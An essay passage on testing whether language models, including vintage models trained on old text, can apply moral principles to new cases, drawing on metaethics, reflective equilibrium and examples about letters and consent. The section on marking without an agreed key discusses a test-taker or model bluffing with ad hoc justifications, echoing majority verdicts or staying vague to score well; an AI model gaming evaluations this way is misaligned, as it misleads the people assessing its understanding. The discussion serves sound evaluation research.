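A vintage model may fail a moral question because it is bad at taking tests. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that the conversational version of Talkie seemed to struggle even with filling in a missing piece of text. An examiner should therefore begin with ordinary questions about letters. If Talkie can't say whether a landlady may steam open a lodger's envelope, its answer about the machine isn't evidence of whether it can apply the principle to a new situation.

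### Later opinion as a mark scheme

Researchers can mark a vintage model's predictions of events against what happened. What people later came to believe may be a less reliable standard for marking its moral verdicts.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of mark in *ProgressGym*, an earlier attempt to model moral change. They made eighteen models by further training separate copies of two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model, on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They described each model's values with nineteen numbers, based on its answers to several thousand questions. In one of their challenges, an AI system learns about human values century by century and gets a higher score the closer its own values are to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues call this score a measure of progress.

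These models can't provide cases that are guaranteed to be new, because they are built on Llama 3, which was trained on modern text before any thirteenth-century text. Further training doesn't fully hide the modern influence. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that the output of a modern model trained further on period prose could fool an automatic judge, but that people could still tell it from authentic text.

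Even if the models were perfect, the score would have a deeper problem, because later opinion can be worse than earlier opinion. In the early twentieth century, many American states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people against their will, and many educated people thought this enlightened. A model trained on texts up to 1890 that came to approve of forced sterilisation would have predicted the next generation's opinion well, but it would not have shown that it understood anything about why it is wrong to injure people. Qiu and colleagues had changes such as the abolition of slavery in mind, but we count abolition as progress because slavery was wrong, not because abolition came later.

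It is also hard to say whose opinions a vintage model's answers should be compared with. Yakura and colleagues checked eight of Talkie's verdicts against the oldest available American polls, the earliest from the 1930s, and five matched. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight more than a third of the time. Talkie's answers also don't consistently reflect the year 1930. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by a historian who tested it, reports that when he asked it the year a hundred times, the median answer was around 1860. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that such models reflect the texts that happened to survive, not the minds of the people who lived at the time.

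An examiner can avoid most of this by testing a principle that has changed little. Many people in 1900 would have agreed with people today that a landlady shouldn't open her lodger's letters, but may read one aloud if he has broken his glasses and asks her to. If TypewriterLM answered that she also shouldn't play the messages on his answering machine unless he asked, the examiner could mark the answer right without having to decide whether the morals of 1900 or of today were better.

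## Who decides what the right answer to a new case is?

Nearly everyone agrees that a landlady shouldn't open her lodger's letters, but people agree less about newer cases. Suppose Ruth's brother wants a program that talks like their late grandmother. He would have to feed it the letters she wrote to a friend, which the friend's family has returned. No person would read them. The rule about letters lets people decide who knows what they write, but it is unclear whether a program knows anything, or whether the dead still have a say. An examiner who grades answers on the assumption that making the program is wrong may only be testing whether learners agree with him.

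Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or of people recruited online. They think no such standard can give the moral truth, except in extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three examiners agree that the brother acts wrongly if and only if the program counts as a reader and the dead still have a say over who reads their letters.

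| | Is the program a reader? | Do the dead keep their say? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examiner B | Yes | No | No |
| Examiner C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A learner who agreed with the majority on the first two questions and drew the conclusion that follows would lose a mark for reasoning correctly. Snoswell and colleagues cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on how combined judgements can become inconsistent.

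### What would make an answer correct?

Philosophers disagree about what makes an answer key correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces the dispute with a question adapted from Plato's *Euthyphro*: do we take certain acts to be wrong because they are wrong, or are they wrong because we take them to be? Moral realists choose the first option. They think there is a fact about whether the brother may use the letters, whatever anyone thinks, and that extending the letter rule correctly means finding that fact.

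Constructivists think that what is wrong depends on us, often on what people would accept under a suitable procedure. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. An examiner would compare objections. Letter writers could object to a principle that let heirs feed the letters to programs, since they might have written less freely if they had expected it. The brother could object to a principle that forbade this, since it would deny him a comfort that seems to harm nobody. The correct answer depends on which objection is more reasonable. Scanlon seems to be a realist about the underlying reasons, so one can combine constructivism with realism.

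Constructivists also disagree about whether everyone would reach the same answers. Sharon Street, who calls her view Humean, thinks the answers depend partly on the values a person starts with. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, might have no reason not to do it. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks even Caligula would have the same moral reasons as everyone else. If Street is right, an examiner may need different answer keys for different learners. The father who thinks children have no claim to privacy could get full marks for reading his son's messages, as long as his values were coherent.

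Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Simon Blackburn, who calls his version quasi-realism, thinks a learner can still make moral mistakes, although expressivism seems to leave nothing to get wrong. He agrees with the realists on Plato's question that our disapproval doesn't make an act wrong. In his view, we make mistakes by holding attitudes we would give up if we knew more or were less partial. A correct extension of a principle to a new case is then one that a person could still endorse with more knowledge and less partiality.

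All these views can distinguish Ruth from Martin. For a realist, Ruth responds to what makes it wrong to read the messages, while Martin responds to whether something is on paper. A constructivist can say that Martin knows only some of the procedure's earlier results, whereas Ruth can work out its result for a phone. An expressivist can point to the different features their attitudes respond to, even though expressivism seems to give Ruth less to understand. Martin disapproves of opening envelopes but would have little to say if asked why the paper matters, while Ruth disapproves of overriding the writer's choice and would still disapprove after thinking about it.

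None of these views gives an examiner an answer key for new cases. A realist can be mistaken about the moral facts, people may disagree about whose objection is more reasonable, and nobody knows in advance what they would endorse after more reflection.

### When the principle is wrong

John Rawls proposed a method called reflective equilibrium for working out what to think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people start with their considered judgements, the ones they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that explain these judgements and extend them to other cases. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, they can revise either, and they continue until the two agree. Even firm convictions, such as Rawls's opposition to religious intolerance, are only "provisional fixed points".

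Ruth's principle is that people should decide who knows what they write to one another. It fits her verdicts on the phone, the diary and the letter on the noticeboard. Suppose her doctor writes to a specialist about a lump in her neck, and both doctors refuse to show her the letter. Her principle allows them to refuse, because they wrote it to each other. Yet she is sure she is entitled to see it. Self-interest might be swaying her, so she imagines that the patient is a stranger, and she is still sure the patient is entitled to see the letter.

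Ruth could add an exception for letters about the person who wants to read them. But her sister once wrote to a friend that Ruth was impossible to live with, and Ruth doesn't think she was entitled to read that. The difference seems to be that the doctors will use their letter to decide what happens to her, so she limits the exception to letters that other people use to make decisions about the reader. The narrower exception also covers a confidential reference from her old employer, which she had always assumed she shouldn't see. She may decide that the principle is right and that her assumption was only a habit.

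If Ruth rewrites her principle after every awkward case, it will fit her judgements without supporting them. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore wants a principle to have some support from beliefs that don't rest on the same judgements. Ruth already believed that patients should consent to their treatment before she thought about doctors' letters. She can't properly consent to an operation if her doctors hide what they know, so this belief gives the exception independent support.

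An examiner who based his answer key on Ruth's original principle would mark her wrong about the doctors' letter. If Martin had memorised that principle, he would get the mark. But Ruth's answer is better, because she noticed that the principle left out something important. The examiner shouldn't reward everyone who rejects the expected verdict, but he can ask what else the learner would now have to change. Ruth can say that she has changed her mind about references, which someone who just wanted to read the letter probably hasn't thought about.

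Reflective equilibrium is less helpful with the grandmother's letters, because Ruth may have no firm judgement about them that could correct her principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions generative AI as an area where people may have no earlier judgements. They are then free to form new ones that fit or conflict with a principle. Two careful people could therefore reach different verdicts about the brother's program without either misusing the method.

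### The examinee who is ahead of the examiner

In 1750, English law required both people to consent to a marriage and punished rape with death, but it exempted husbands who raped their wives. In a treatise published in 1736, sixty years after his death, the judge Matthew Hale wrote that a wife had given her consent by marrying and could not take it back.

Until the House of Lords abolished the exception in 1991, English law generally did not treat a husband who forced his wife to have sex as guilty of rape. Suppose an examiner before then asks a young woman whether a husband may do this. She says no, because agreeing to marry someone isn't agreeing to sex on every occasion for the rest of one's life. The examiner marks her wrong, and may even think she has applied a formula about consent to a case that everybody knows is an exception.

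The examiner could have learned more by asking her about a sailor who wants to stop working mid-voyage. If she were only applying a formula, she would presumably say that he may stop once he no longer consents. If she understood why consent matters, she might say that the others on board need his work to get home alive, whereas nobody's life depends on a wife's submission.

But we call her ahead of her time because we agree with her. Someone else in 1750 might have argued from the accepted principle that people must keep their agreements that a man who sells himself into slavery must remain a slave. Many of his contemporaries would have rejected this conclusion, and so do we. An examiner who hears an unusual answer has to judge it without knowing whether later generations will agree with it.

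Michele Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, gives some reason to think that the examiner doesn't have to wait. She argues that moral progress in belief involves a deeper grasp of concepts that people already have. She attributes the wrongs of past societies largely to people's refusal to examine what they were doing, not to ignorance of new moral ideas. Hale's argument fits this account well. He defended the exception by claiming that the wife had consented, so he already accepted that consent mattered. The examiner could have asked himself whether he would let anyone else give irrevocable, lifelong consent to what another person did to their body.

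In Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, the philosopher Julia Hermann objects to Moody-Adams's view that people typically gain an insight first and then change their practices. Hermann thinks that insights and practices affect each other. People work out what justice means partly by drafting laws, trying out policies and experiencing injustice, and some of the changes that teach them most are made for other reasons. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, she argues that progress comes mainly from changes in the social and economic conditions under which people judge and in what they are in a position to know.

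In 1750, an English wife could own very little and could hardly ever leave her husband, so few people had seen a marriage in which a wife's refusal counted for much. Parliament widened wives' rights to divorce and property in the nineteenth century, and this may have changed people's views more than any argument about consent did. If so, the examiner's mistake is weaker evidence that he didn't understand consent. He may have made it because he had never seen such a marriage, much as the person from a place without phones mistook the screen for a noticeboard.

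Some moral advances also seem to have required new concepts. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* lists genocide and sexual harassment among his examples. In 1960, a secretary could know that her employer's sexual attention was unwelcome and that he might sack her for refusing him, but have no word for the wrong he was doing her. Moody-Adams could reply that people could understand the new term because they already understood coercion and unfairness. That is probably true, but an examiner in 1960 might still have treated the secretary's complaint as one about bad manners.

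### Marking without an agreed key

A test could avoid the problem by using only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as who should sit up with an adopted child who is ill. But a clever test-taker can pass by predicting what most people would say without knowing why. This method would also have given the young woman in 1750 a failing mark, because most people then agreed on the wrong answer.

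She would have done better if the examiner had ignored her verdict and marked her reasons. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 27 of the 69 papers assessed the quality of models' reasoning, but none investigated whether the verdicts were based on the stated reasons. A good advocate could therefore score highly without believing the argument. Lazar observes that current models can easily produce an ad hoc justification for any side of a problem. An examiner who relies on a marking scheme written in advance, like the philosophers' criteria in *MoReBench*, may also give no credit for a good reason that the scheme leaves out.

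The examiner can make the advocate's task harder by changing the fact that the argument depends on. Suppose the brother says his program is harmless because nobody will find out what is in the letters. The examiner can add that the program sometimes quotes the letters to visitors. If the brother still thinks the program is harmless but gives a new reason, his first reason probably wasn't the basis for his verdict.

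Twenty-eight of the papers checked for consistency, which doesn't require an agreed verdict on any case. But Martin could pass by condemning whatever is on paper and permitting everything else. A more careful bluffer could remember his earlier answers and make the later ones match. Lazar, following Rawls, treats a conflict between judgements as a reason to reconsider them, and he doesn't want learners to stick rigidly to their past ones. An examiner who agrees has to distinguish a change of mind from a contradiction. Ruth's new view of references conflicts with her old one, so the examiner should ask which of her earlier answers she still accepts before taking off marks.

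Lazar proposes accepting any reasonable answer, meaning one that is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. Snoswell and colleagues, who include Lazar, add that a reasonable agent judges similar cases consistently and makes reasonable mistakes, which other people can anticipate. They draw on Rawls's view that people in a free society will keep disagreeing about deep moral questions and still have to cooperate. Accepting any reasonable answer seems a fair way to mark the case of the grandmother's letters. A learner could get full marks for either "yes, if he keeps the program to himself" or "no, because she was writing to one friend" by defending the answer well.

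A test-taker with a shallow understanding can stay within the range of acceptable answers by being vague. "He should talk to the family and respect her wishes as far as possible" would offend almost nobody, and it fits nearly any question about the dead. The examiner can require a decision by adding that the family disagrees and nobody knows what she wanted.

A harder problem is that the society of the day sets the range of acceptable answers. In 1750, the young woman could have reasoned better than anyone else in the room and still given an unacceptable answer. An examiner could read such answers more closely instead of failing them, but he would then spend some of his time on cranks. Whether he should depends on what the test is for. If a company wants to know whether its model can advise the public, an answer that most people find outrageous may be a problem even if it is right. It isn't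 a problem if the company only wants to know whether the model understands.

### Cultural differences

Suppose Amina grew up in a household where a letter to one person was news for the whole family. She opens a letter addressed to her cousin Yusuf and reads it aloud at dinner. Ruth would think this was wrong, but the examiner shouldn't mark Amina down before he finds out why she and Ruth disagree.

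Amina may have the same principle as Ruth. If everyone who writes to the household expects the whole family to hear the letter, they have chosen the whole family as their audience. The examiner can test whether Amina shares Ruth's principle by adding that the envelope is marked "for Yusuf only". If Amina now leaves it sealed, she and Ruth agree about what matters, and only the facts were different.

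If Amina opens the letter anyway because she thinks families are entitled to know one another's affairs, she has a different principle. The examiner can still test how well she understands it, perhaps by asking whether the family may also read their lodger's letters. If she says yes because they come through the same door, she has misapplied her own principle, since the lodger isn't family. But an answer that looks like a misapplication may not be one. Amina might refuse to open her grandfather's letters because she thinks elders decide what the family needs to know, so the examiner would have to ask for her reason.

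He could easily miss this if he took his own principle for granted. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theoretical frameworks behind tests of language models came from Western philosophy and psychology, though one of the few exceptions used ancient Sanskrit moral tales. An examiner who assumed Ruth's principle would conclude that Amina had misapplied it to Yusuf's letter, even though she had never accepted it.

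One can still ask which principle is better. Feleppa (2000), in *Review of Familiar Places*, reports that Moody-Adams's book on morality and culture aims to establish "a plausible conception of moral objectivity". Someone who shares that aim will expect the question to have an answer, while a Humean constructivist may think that Ruth and Amina are each right, given their different values. Amina's own family may also disagree about which principle is better. If Yusuf objects that he wants to read his letters before everyone else hears them, the examiner can't treat Amina's answer as her culture's answer.
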